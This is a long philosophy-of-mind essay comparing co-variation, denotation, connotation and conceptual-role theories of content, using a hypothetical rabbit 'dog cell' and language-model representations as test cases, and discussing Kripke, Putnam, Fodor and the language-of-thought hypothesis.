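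Mill thought proper names were different because they denote without connoting anything. Dartmouth got its name from its position at the mouth of the River Dart, but it could keep the name even if an earthquake moved the river. Mill compared naming to a robber in the *Arabian Nights* chalking a house so that he can find it again. The chalk distinguishes the house from its neighbours but doesn't describe it, and Morgiana foils the plan by chalking the other houses too.

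Mill thought a word's meaning lies in what it connotes, so he concluded that proper names strictly have no meaning. Philosophers now often use "Millian" for the view that a name's meaning is the thing it names, but Mill didn't hold that view. He did hold that words name things, not our ideas of them. He points out in *Of Names* that someone who says the sun is the cause of day doesn't mean that thinking of the sun makes them think of day.

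### Frege, Russell and the planet Venus

If proper names only denote, it is hard to see how anyone could learn much from a true statement that one thing is another. "Tully" and "Cicero" are two names for the same Roman orator, and Mill held that "Tully is Cicero" conveys only that both names are marks for the same object. The statement then gives us information only about the names, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Language and logic* explains. That may be nearly right for Tully, but the people who discovered that the morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus learned something about the sky.

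In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege proposed that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently, perhaps as the bright body visible before sunrise and the bright body visible after sunset. Someone can understand both expressions and still learn something from being told that they refer to the same planet.

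Frege's sense differs from Mill's connotation, although people often confuse the two. The English translation Sider quotes in *Frege on Sense and Reference* glosses "sense" as "connotation, meaning". For Frege, proper names have senses, but for Mill they connote nothing. Mill's "white" connotes an attribute of the snow, whereas a sense is a way of thinking of something, which different speakers can share. Frege's reference also differs from Mill's denotation. Mill's "white" denotes snow and paper, but for Frege such a word refers to something abstract, which he called a concept. The Logic Museum's editor therefore thinks that Mill's distinction is closer to the one Frege drew between concepts and objects.

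Bertrand Russell tried to do without senses. On his 1905 theory, "The author of the *Iliad* was blind" means that exactly one person wrote the *Iliad* and that this person was blind. Mill had already noticed that "the" implies there was only one. Russell treated most ordinary names as short for descriptions of this kind. If "Moses" is short for "the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt", then "Moses didn't exist" means only that no one man did that, and we don't have to find a non-existent Moses for the sentence to be about.

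Despite their disagreements, Frege and Russell both held that a name applies to a thing because the thing fits a condition associated with the name. Their views and Mill's account of general words are all connotation theories in a broad sense.

### Kripke's and Putnam's objections

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, that names aren't short for descriptions. Suppose "Aristotle" meant "the greatest man who studied with Plato". If Aristotle had never gone into philosophy, some other student of Plato's would have fitted the description, and so would have been Aristotle. But we can easily suppose that Aristotle himself never went into philosophy. Likewise, Moses might have chosen to stay at the Egyptian court. Perhaps nobody would then have led the Israelites out of Egypt, but Moses would still have existed.

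A description might determine what a name refers to without being what the name means. Kripke's example is someone who introduces "one metre" as the length of a particular stick at a particular time. If someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre at that time. So "one metre" doesn't mean "the length of that stick", even though the stick determined which length the phrase stands for. Kripke criticised Frege for using "sense" both for an expression's meaning and for whatever determines its reference.

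Kripke doubted that a description even determines a name's reference for most speakers. Many people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and Gödel took the credit. If the description determined the reference, these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along, but Kripke thought they would clearly have been talking about Gödel. On his alternative, they refer to Gödel because a chain of speakers passed the name on to them from people who knew him.

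Not everyone accepts that this example settles the matter. Ron Mallon and colleagues used experiments on people's judgements about Gödel and Schmidt to challenge arguments that presuppose Kripke's view. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that those experiments don't really bear on the dispute and that testing the two theories would require quite different data. McKinsey (1978), in *Kripke's Objections to Description Theories of Names*, thinks Kripke's cases count against theories that tie a name to a single description, but not against theories on which a name refers to whatever fits enough of a cluster of descriptions.

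The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued for a similar conclusion about general words. This is the source of the Twin Earth story. The water-like liquid in Twin Earth's lakes has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth has the same thoughts, feelings and interests. The argument is then:

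1. Oscar and his counterpart associate the same attributes with the word "water".
2. Oscar's word denotes H₂O and not XYZ, while his counterpart's denotes XYZ and not H₂O.
3. If the associated attributes determined what a word denotes, the two words would denote the same thing.
4. Therefore, the associated attributes don't determine what a word denotes.

The second premise needs the most support, because Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam answers that when we point to a liquid and call it water, we mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what we have been calling water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take a lot of science. In 1750 Oscar would have been mistaken to call XYZ water, and a chemist a century later could have corrected the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

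A defender of connotation can add location to the attributes. If Oscar thinks of water as the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes *around here*, his word denotes H₂O and his counterpart's denotes XYZ. This gets the denotations right, but the two men still have the same description in mind. Their words denote different things because the men are in different places, as Putnam argued.

Putnam also gave an everyday example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. His concepts couldn't explain why the two words referred to different trees, so he concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

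People who can't recognise an elm can still use the word because they defer to others who can. Some philosophers have suggested that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could borrow reference this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this because they think words have literal meanings only when speakers have certain intentions. For example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. It turns out to be a cricket bat. They think most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention helps determine what "bat" meant.

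Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for denying that language models have such intentions is less convincing. It relies partly on the claim that training on text gives a model no information about what words refer to. But on Scarantino's definition, text about bats carries information about bats, because it changes the probability of facts about them. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion is about the words a model produces. A state inside a model, like the rabbit's cell, might have content even if nobody intends it to.

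### What gives a state its content, and what the content is

A co-variation account explains why the rabbit's cell is about one thing and not another, while a denotation theory specifies what kind of thing the content is, namely the dogs, or perhaps the property of being a dog. These are separate questions, just as how someone came to own something in a field is separate from whether they own the land or only the right to graze sheep on it. We can therefore hold both views by saying that the cell denotes dogs, and that it does so because dogs make it fire.

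Kripke's stick helps show why this combination makes sense. It determined which length "one metre" stands for, but the phrase doesn't mean anything about a stick. Likewise, co-variation could determine that the cell is about dogs without the firing meaning *whatever usually makes this cell fire*.

Co-variation is harder to combine with connotation, because the two theories give rival explanations of why a state applies to dogs. On a connotation theory, the state applies to dogs because it implies certain attributes and dogs have them. On a co-variation account, it applies to dogs because it depends on them, and the rabbit need not associate any attributes with dogs. Frege's senses add a further difficulty, because they are meant to differ even when the thing in the world is the same, and co-variation only relates a state to things in the world.

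Mill's theory conflicts less with co-variation accounts, because attributes belong to things in the world. On the lawlike version of co-variation, the cell depends on a property, such as being a dog, so one could say that the cell connotes this property because it co-varies with it. Mill also recognised abstract names like "whiteness", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Stuart Mill* explains, denote attributes instead of objects. We couldn't determine from recordings whether a cell that tracks doghood applies to each dog, as "white" applies to each white thing, or stands for the property, as "whiteness" does.

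A connotation theory may also need something like co-variation in the end. If "dog" applies to dogs because it implies being furry, the thought of fur needs content too, and adding more attributes only postpones explaining where content comes from.

### Content, role, or both

Fodor combined co-variation with denotation in a view he called informational atomism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued against all versions of the view that a concept's content depends on its role in thought. For Fodor, the content of the concept *dog* is what it denotes, and what it denotes depends on its relation to the world. He treated the differences that Frege explained by sense as differences between vehicles.

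Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain this with the story of Oedipus, who married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. On Fodor's view, the thoughts "I am marrying Jocasta" and "I am marrying my mother" have the same content for Oedipus. But they are different sentences in an inner language, much as "Tully" and "Cicero" are different words. Since the brain's processes respond to a sentence's form and not its content, one thought could lead Oedipus to go through with the wedding even though the other would have made him flee.

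Such cases must be rare, or content would be of little use in predicting what people do. Fodor compared the match between content and vehicle to the match between looking like a dollar bill and being one, which the police maintain by arresting counterfeiters. Brook and Stainton complain that he never identifies what maintains the match between content and vehicle. He argues only that people usually know the facts on which their plans depend, so cases like that of Oedipus are accidents. Brook and Stainton suggest that if anything keeps such cases rare, it is natural selection, which Fodor was reluctant to invoke.

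Conceptual-role theories hold that a state gets its content from its relations to other states, a view Fodor rejected. The thought that something is a dog has its content partly because anyone who thinks it will infer that the thing is an animal. On this view, *Jocasta* and *my mother* differ in content because Oedipus draws different conclusions from them. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, by a self-described long-term proponent of such theories, charges Fodor and his co-author Ernie Lepore with a version of what Gilbert Ryle called the "Fido"-Fido fallacy. This is the assumption that for every word there is one thing that is its meaning.

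It is hard to say which inferences count on these theories. A vet draws many conclusions about dogs that the rest of us don't. If all of them contribute to her concept, then she and her clients never have quite the same thought about a dog. If only some do, the theory needs a way of choosing them that doesn't already depend on what the concept means. The rabbit's cell raises the opposite problem, because its role is too limited to settle what it means. It makes the rabbit's legs move, which doesn't distinguish *dog* from *predator* or even from *run*.

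Two-factor theories, which Ned Block and others defended in the 1980s, combine a causal or informational relation, which gives a state its denotation, with the state's role in thinking. Oedipus's two thoughts share a denotation but differ in role. Critics ask what makes the two factors match. If they are independent, a state could presumably denote dogs while having the role of a thought about teapots, and it isn't clear what such a state would mean.

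### Six test cases

The table compares the theories on six kinds of case. "Connotation" here means the version of the theory that gives senses or descriptions to names as well as to general words.

| Case | Co-variation | Denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: a fox makes someone think "dog" | An error only if we can exclude "dog or fox" | An error, since foxes aren't dogs | An error if the fox lacks an associated attribute |
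| Two names for one thing | Usually the same content | Same content | Different contents |
| Properties that always go together | Different contents only if the properties could come apart | Same content, unless states denote properties | Different contents |
| Unicorns and the planet Vulcan | Perhaps a law about unicorns, but none about Vulcan | Nothing to denote | Attributes that nothing has |
| Logical words | Nothing to cause the thought | Abstract functions | No obvious attributes |
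| Twin Earth | Different on the causal version, same on the lawlike version | Different contents | Same content |

A denotation theorist can easily say why the thought about the fox is false, but only by assuming that the concept denotes only dogs, rather than dogs or foxes. The disjunction problem is to explain why it does. A connotation theorist seems to do better, but whether they do depends on which attributes make up the concept. If someone thinks of dogs as furry, four-legged animals with long muzzles, foxes fit that description too. A co-variation theorist can fairly reply that every theory has to explain error and that the other two haven't yet done so.

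Venus causes both thoughts about the morning star and thoughts about the evening star, so a causal account gives them the same content. A statistical account could separate them, because the first correlates with Venus before dawn and the second with Venus after sunset. But these contents are narrow in the same way as "dog in good light", which Usher and Rupert had to exclude to get "dog". If they allow such contents, the rabbit's cell no longer means *dog*, and if they don't, they can't distinguish the two thoughts.

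The co-variation theorist can instead say, as Fodor does, that the thoughts differ only as vehicles. This explains Oedipus's behaviour well but fits the discovery about Venus less well, since it implies that the astronomers connected two inner names without gaining any new content. Brook and Stainton add that Fodor's reply suits the causal version of co-variation better than the lawlike one. A single woman actually caused both of Oedipus's thoughts, but the lawlike version needs a single disposition that gives them the same content. Brook and Stainton can't find one, because being disposed to think "Jocasta" is different from being disposed to think "Mother".

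Putnam's example of properties that go together is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every animal with one organ has the other, the two phrases denote the same animals, yet they differ in meaning. A co-variation theorist can reply as with the frog's flies, by asking which property a state would co-vary with if an animal had a heart but no kidney.

That reply isn't available for the American philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a rabbit and an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear that is still attached. As with *triangular* and *trilateral*, neither can occur without the other, though a rabbit and its ear are different things. Fodor suggested a test that uses inference. Suppose a speaker has two words that mean either *rabbit* and *front half of a rabbit*, or *part of a rabbit* and *part of the front half of a rabbit*. Nothing is both a rabbit and the front half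 of one, but an ear is both part of a rabbit and part of its front half. So if the speaker sometimes accepts that both words apply to the same thing, the words are about parts.

Brook and Stainton object that this brings in a little conceptual role, and that it is hard to admit only a little. They also ask what ensures that a habit of combining symbols matches the difference between rabbits and their parts. They suggest that rabbits have different causal powers from rabbit parts, and that it is presumably the rabbits' powers that make the word "rabbit" co-vary with them. This would keep content a matter of causal relations to the world, but as they acknowledge, it goes beyond co-variation. The rabbit's own cell poses a further problem, because it might mean *undetached dog part*, and a single cell doesn't combine symbols in a way that Fodor's test could use.

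Although unicorns have never caused a thought, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lawlike version can account for thoughts of them, since there could be a law that unicorns cause such thoughts even if there are no unicorns. The lawlike version has more trouble with thoughts of Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers believed orbited closer to the sun than Mercury. Laws relate properties to one another, so no law can connect a thought with one particular planet.

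The theorist could instead break the thought into parts. A thought of a unicorn might consist of representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them, with co-variation supplying the content of each. For Vulcan, the parts would presumably form something like *the planet inside Mercury's orbit*, which is a description of the kind Russell had in mind. This gives the thought content only if the theorist adopts a connotation theory for that name, which then faces Kripke's objections to such theories. Kripke's view has a problem here too, since he admits that anyone who gives up descriptions as meanings needs another analysis of statements like "Moses didn't exist".

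A denotation theory handles names for nonexistent things worse than either of the others. If a name's content is the thing it denotes, then "Vulcan" has no content, and neither does the name of any other nonexistent planet. But the astronomers who looked for Vulcan were looking for something in particular.

Words and symbols like "and", "not" and "+" raise a different problem, because they don't stand for things that could cause anything. A denotation theorist can say that "not" stands for the function that turns truths into falsehoods and vice versa, but that function is abstract, so it can't make a cell fire. A conceptual-role theory works well here. We can infer both A and B from "A and B", and we can infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately. Someone who reasons this way with a word has about as good a claim to mean *and* by it as anyone could have.

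Most causal theorists concede that co-variation doesn't explain the content of every state. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor stated their theories as sufficient conditions for content, which leaves room for other states to get their content in other ways. This is a reasonable reply about logical words, which differ from "dog" in an obvious way. It is rather ad hoc for unicorns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, since a unicorn would be an ordinary physical object if one existed. Logical words and unicorns don't threaten the claim that co-variation is sufficient, but rabbit parts do, because a state that co-varies perfectly with rabbits also co-varies perfectly with rabbit parts, and this leaves its content unsettled.

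Co-variation theorists disagree about Twin Earth. On the causal version, Oscar's thoughts are about H₂O because H₂O has caused them, and his counterpart's are about XYZ. Rupert's test gives the same result because it counts only a thinker's actual encounters. Brook and Stainton argue that on the lawlike version, the two men's thoughts have the same content. Oscar would also think "water" if someone handed him a glass of XYZ, and his counterpart would do the same with H₂O, so both men's thoughts would be about either liquid and Oscar wouldn't be making a mistake about the XYZ.

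Fodor replied that no Twin Earth exists, in our world or in any world with laws much like ours. He is probably right about the planet, but people did confuse jadeite with nephrite for a long time, so there are real cases of different substances that nobody could tell apart. A two-factor theorist can accept both verdicts, because on this theory the two men's thoughts have the same role but different denotations. The shared role explains why both men reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and the different denotations explain why only one of them is right about what fills the lakes on Earth.

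Someone who relies on co-variation alone has to choose between the lawlike and causal versions, and the choice also affects when Swampman, the duplicate that lightning creates by chance, has thoughts with content. The lawlike version, which Fodor preferred, gives his thoughts content from the start, because he would think "dog" if he met one. The causal version gives Oscar's thoughts different content from his counterpart's, but it implies that Swampman can't think about a thing until it has caused a thought in him.

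## Where does the analogy between internal states and words fail?

The rabbit cell's firing is like a word for dogs in some ways. Both could denote dogs, and a fox could cause a mistake with either, so parts of our theories of words also apply to the firing. But some theories of meaning rely on properties of words that the firing lacks, so the best theory of words may not explain the firing's content.

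### Speakers and inner readers

"Dog" means what it does because of a convention among English speakers, who could have used the same sound for cats. Speakers' intentions matter too. In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita says "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is something to wear, but in British English it can also be the luggage space in a car, so what she has said depends on which convention she intends to follow. She can't choose freely, though, because in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to understand "boot" as part of a car.

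Rabbits have no conventions about the cell, and its firing isn't an attempt to tell anyone anything. If the firing has a content, rabbits couldn't change it by agreement, because it would depend only on what sets off the cell, what the firing leads to, or the history behind them. So the firing has no content under a theory that explains meaning by convention, or by speakers' intentions as Grice's does. This is hardly evidence that the firing is meaningless, since these theories were meant to explain communication.

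One could try to put the audience inside the animal. Perhaps the firing means *dog* because some other part of the rabbit's brain reads it that way. This leads to a regress:

1. The firing means *dog* only because an inner reader understands it to mean *dog*.
2. To understand it that way, the reader must have a state of its own that represents dogs.
3. That state needs a reader too, for the same reason as the firing.
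4. Therefore, there must be an endless series of readers, and none of them explains where content comes from.

Critics have raised a similar objection to the view that people think in an inner language, called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the standard reply, which in effect rejects the objection's first step. People think *in* Mentalese rather than perceiving or interpreting it, and one brain event leads to another without anything having to understand either. Laurence and Margolis argue that the regress arguments also assume that the only reason to believe in Mentalese is to explain the feature of public language that starts the regress, such as the fact that people understand it, and they think there are other good reasons to believe in it.

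The reply stops the regress, but it also rules out one way of explaining content. "Dog" means dogs to an English speaker partly because she understands the word. Nobody can explain an inner state's content that way, so the content must come from something else, such as the state's causes or its use. Millikan's consumer, which turns the firing into running, doesn't restart the regress, because it can do its job without understanding anything.

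The experimenter is a reader, and people easily find meaning in things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt a story of Putnam's in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Anyone who sees it will read it as being about a bat, even if they know how it got there. They call this *ersatz* meaning, because the reader is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. The rabbit cell has a regular connection with dogs, which the trail doesn't have with bats, but the fact that an experimenter can easily read *dog* in a recording is no evidence that the firing means *dog*.

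### Names and experts

Kripke and Putnam explained how people can refer to Gödel, or to elms, while knowing little about them. Their explanations begin with someone naming a thing. To name it, that person has to single it out by looking at it, pointing to it or describing it, and so must already have a thought about it. Such an account can explain how a name gets its content from thoughts, but not how those thoughts got their content.

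Borrowing a name also requires a thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement.

A person's words can denote things that the person can't tell apart. Putnam could use "elm" to mean elms because he could rely on people who knew elms from beeches. A rabbit that can't tell a fox from a dog has no such experts to rely on, so what it can distinguish may well limit what its cells represent.

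Some philosophers think that borrowing a reference takes less than Kripke supposed. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss a case in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that someone by that name proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that she refers to Peano because she got the name from a community that uses it for him, and that a language model trained on that community's text could refer to him too. They allow that reference might require an intention, but think it would have to be very slight.

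Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and do without intentions. They propose that a system can denote the dominant source of a set of information it took in during training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the training text might contain no dominant source for the name. Or the source might be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

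That objection may not defeat the proposal, since a longer stretch of text could have a dominant source even when a single name doesn't. But without intentions, the proposal is another causal theory. The dominant source of the rabbit cell's firing could be dogs, the images they cast on the retina, or dogs and foxes together, so we still need to say which causes count.

### Talking about absent dogs

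People mostly say "dog" when there is no dog in front of them. Suppose a man says it 20 times in a week, and a dog is present on only two of those occasions. He sees 40 dogs that week and mentions only those two. The probability that a dog is present when he says "dog" is then 0.1, and the probability that he says "dog" when one is present is 0.05. The corresponding figures for the rabbit's cell are 0.75 and 0.9. The cell tracks dogs far better than the word does, yet nobody doubts that the word means dogs, while we are unsure whether the cell represents them.

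A co-variation theorist might reply that we should ignore the dogs that prompt no word at all, as a measure like Rupert's does. The man's "dog" then does well, because when a dog makes him name something, he usually says "dog". This reply may be right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a meaningful item is a good sign of what it means. The point also matters for language models, because a state that responds to text about dogs tracks what people say about dogs, which is only loosely connected with where the dogs are.

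Words can be poor trackers of what they refer to because we use them for more than reporting what is present. "Is that a dog?", "The dog has gone" and "If the dog gets out, shut the gate" all contain the word "dog", but none of them states that a dog is present. The word contributes to the claims, questions and orders it appears in but makes no claim by itself. Frege and Russell designed their theories to explain that contribution.

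The rabbit's cell doesn't combine with anything in this way. When it fires, the rabbit bolts, and no firing means *if there is a dog* or *no dog*. The cell's silence doesn't mean *no dog* either, since the cell is presumably also silent when the rabbit is asleep. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) makes a related point about pictures. We can say that there is no rabbit in the park, but a picture can only show a park without a rabbit. The same picture also shows a park without a bandstand, and nothing in it indicates which absence matters.

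A word in a dictionary is neither true nor false. If the firing can be false when a fox causes it, then it must be something like a complete message, closer to a person shouting "Dog!" than to the word "dog". A theory of what single words denote would then be the wrong one to apply to internal states, even if it is a good theory of words.

### Where one state ends and another begins

Words are discrete. Two people can write "dog" in very different handwriting and still write the same word, and no word is halfway between "dog" and "dot". Phrases are also easy to separate into parts. Porot and Mandelbaum point out that we can remove "red" from "a red dog", but we can't easily remove the redness from a picture of a red dog, because the same patch shows both the dog's colour and its shape.

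We can usually tell from spelling whether two written words are the same, but brain states have no spelling to check. A neuron can fire at many rates. If the rabbit's cell fires twelve times a second for a spaniel and nine times for a terrier, we could call this one state that varies in strength or two states. The same cell might also contribute to the rabbit's response to sheep, or respond less to dogs when the rabbit is hungry.

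A co-variation account must first settle which events count as the same state, because that choice can decide the content. The cell fires for 90 dogs and 30 foxes in every 1,000 things that the rabbit meets. Suppose 50 of those dogs make it fire more than ten times a second and none of the foxes do. If we count any firing as the state, the probability of a dog given the state is 0.75, as before. If we count only firing more than ten times a second, the probability is 1, and on Dretske's strict definition the state carries the information that there is a dog, even though nothing about the rabbit or the field has changed.

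Believers in Mentalese have a version of this problem, since they must say what makes two inner symbols the same type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of them now sorts symbols by their neural properties, because differently built brains could presumably have the same thought. Most sort them by the role they play in thinking. This is easy enough for *and*, but for a symbol like *sofa* they have to say which inferences count as part of its role, a difficulty that conceptual-role theories also face.

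Internal states can also be more sensitive to context than printed words are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model assigns "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector that first enters a typical network, but later layers adjust it according to the surrounding words, so by the middle of the network the vectors for the two uses can be quite different. This sensitivity counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, though it also makes the states less like words.

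### Are networks built from atoms?

Researchers disagree about how far this is true of artificial networks. The activity at one stage of a network is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. On one popular view, a network represents a concept as a direction in that space. One pattern of activity can then be the sum of several such directions, much as a phrase contains several words. There can also be more of these directions than neurons, with each neuron contributing to many of them.

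There is plenty of evidence for a modest version of the idea, that networks represent some things as directions. On a bolder version, networks represent everything this way, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If this were true, networks would have a vocabulary, and a long enough list of labels for the directions would be a dictionary.

The bolder version, that all of a network's activity is word-like, goes well beyond the evidence. Finding many word-like directions doesn't show that the rest of the activity is word-like, especially when the method is designed to find directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, and this one includes the order of the days, which the spelling of their names does not. A defender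 could reasonably count small groups of directions as atoms too, but the more shapes we allow, the less the idea predicts and the less the result resembles a vocabulary.

A system may also seem to believe something when none of its internal states corresponds to that belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess programmer who said of a rival's program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for beating the program, although nothing in the code amounted to that instruction. Fodor replied that a system has to represent a rule explicitly only if it consults the rule, which the chess program never does. This protects his theory, but anyone trying to label the program's internal states would find none that corresponds to this apparent belief about its queen.

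### The case for a language of thought

Many philosophers and psychologists nevertheless hold that thinking is much like using a language. William of Ockham worked out a detailed version of this view in about 1323, and Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On Fodor's version, to believe that whales are mammals is to have a sentence of Mentalese with that meaning playing the role of a belief, or, as philosophers put it, in one's "belief box". The same sentence could be in the "desire box" of someone who wished that whales were mammals. The theory therefore separates what a thought is about from whether the thinker accepts it, and no such separation is possible in the rabbit's cell.

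Mentalese has no pronunciation, and nobody uses it to communicate. Its defenders can accept that inner symbols have no speakers or conventions. They claim that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that a thought's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together.

One argument that internal states are like words starts from the number of thoughts we could have. You can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, with no obvious limit except memory and patience. A finite brain could do this with a finite stock of symbols and rules for combining them that it could apply repeatedly. Critics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so there may be no unlimited ability to explain.

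A second argument avoids that reply. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and this is a psychological law, not an accident.
2. A theory of thought should explain why it is a law.
3. The only way to explain it is to suppose that both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. Therefore, thoughts have parts that the thinker can rearrange.

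They made a similar argument about inference. Anyone who can conclude that it is raining from "It is raining and it is cold" can draw the same kind of conclusion from other claims joined by *and*, presumably because one mental operation applies to any claim of that form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the view that the mind is a neural network *instead of* a system of symbols. They didn't deny that a network could have both thoughts about John and Mary. They objected that one could just as easily build a network that had only one of them, so being a network doesn't explain why we have both.

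Some critics reject the first premise, saying that thought is less systematic than this. Others reject the third. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick, for instance, offered an evolutionary explanation that doesn't involve structured symbols. David Chalmers and Paul Smolensky argued that a network's representations can be structured without literally containing their parts. A pattern of activity for *John loves Mary* might contain no separate piece for *John*, although further computation could recover *John* from the pattern. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such patterns don't explain systematic inference as well as real parts do. Murat Aydede thinks that a network sensitive to this kind of structure may be using Mentalese in another physical form.

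The third premise is the weakest, because it is very hard to show that an explanation is the *only* one. Recent defenders no longer rely on it. *The best game in town* (2023), by Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, instead surveys evidence from several branches of psychology and concludes that a language-like format turns up regularly. The survey identifies six properties that characterise such a format. Porot and Mandelbaum explain them in their later article:

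- It has discrete parts.
- A part stays the same when its role changes, as *Abdel* does in *Abdel drove Louise* and *Louise drove Abdel*.
- Applying a predicate to a subject gives something true or false, as in *pigs fly*.
- It has logical operators such as *not* and *if*.
- The form of one thought can lead automatically to the next.
- Its symbols can stand for abstract things such as justice.

A particular system might lack some of these, but finding one should make it more likely that the others are there too.

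Researchers have looked for logical operators in young children and animals by hiding rewards in cups. In the simplest version, the experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, shows which cup is empty, and lets the subject choose. Picking the other cup looks like the inference "A or B; not A; therefore B", but a subject who merely avoids empty cups would do the same. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain a reward, but either cup in the other pair might be empty, so avoiding the empty cup is no longer enough to find the best choice. Researchers still disagree about whether success requires logical symbols or only an imagined picture of where the rewards could be.

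Evidence also comes from adults, who take longer to judge a conclusion false when it follows validly from the premises they have read, even if the experimenter has told them to consider only whether it is believable. This suggests that they pick up logical form without trying to.

The survey drew about thirty published commentaries. One of them, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), counters that the hypothesis is only a source of models, "always wrong, sometimes useful", because the underlying processes may never fully meet its requirements. The psychologist Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors agree that language-like representations are part of the best account, but think we can't understand them without the other parts. The reply by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, is modest, and its title calls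 the hypothesis a working one. Fodor had also allowed that images might exist alongside sentences in the mind.

The evidence makes it reasonable to think that some human reasoning uses something like sentences, but it doesn't follow that a cell in a rabbit's visual system is a word in a sentence. Even if every thought were a sentence of Mentalese, the language of thought hypothesis would explain only how the meaning of *John loves Mary* depends on the meanings of *John*, *loves* and *Mary*, not how those simple symbols came to mean anything. Fodor needed his separate theory of asymmetric dependence to explain that.

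### Labels as translations

An experimenter who writes "dog cell" in a notebook is translating the firing of the rabbit's cell into English, and the English word has its own denotation and connotation. "Dog" denotes chihuahuas and sleeping greyhounds, which may not set off the cell, and excludes foxes, which sometimes do. It connotes being a mammal and belonging to a certain species, but nothing in the rabbit need correspond to those attributes. Readers of the notebook will also bring their own feelings about dogs, which rabbits are unlikely to share.

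Quine's example of a rabbit and its attached parts comes from *Word and Object* (1960), where he uses it to show how little evidence a translator may have. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She can test this translation by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether speakers agree. But if "gavagai" meant *attached rabbit part*, or *rabbit stage* (a brief period in a rabbit's life), speakers would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions.

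She could point to the animal's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would favour *rabbit* only if the phrase she translates as "the same as" does mean that. If it means *part of the same animal as*, a yes fits *rabbit part* equally well. Quine thought that she could always adjust the rest of her translation in this way, and concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

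The experimenter recording from the rabbit's cell is in a worse position than the linguist, who can ask a speaker questions and observe whether the speaker agrees. The experimenter has only records of when the cell fires, and these are equally consistent with the cell representing *dog*, *attached dog part* or *brief stage of a dog*.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar idea to argue against the view that language models' words get their meaning from the training data. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If this community's text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly end up exactly like one trained on English. But what people write depends partly on how things are. A community whose word "dog" denoted teapots would presumably write different sentences with it, unless someone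 had chosen the new interpretation so that every true sentence stayed true, as Quine did with rabbit parts. The thought experiment works only for interpretations of this kind, and it is less clear that they should worry us.

More evidence could help the experimenter, though not equally with every alternative:

- He can present things that the candidates treat differently, such as a fox in good light or a stuffed dog. This helps to separate *dog* from *dog or fox* and from *dog-shaped thing*.
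- He can make the cell fire artificially and see what the rabbit does. If it bolts, that counts against *food*, but it doesn't decide between *dog* and *predator*.
- He can let a dog walk behind a shed and see whether the rabbit watches for one animal to come out at the other side. If the firing helps the rabbit follow a single animal over time, *dog* fits better than *dog part* or *dog stage*.
- He can look for other states with which the firing combines. A system that counted dogs, and for which one dog and its four legs made one and not five, would be better evidence still.

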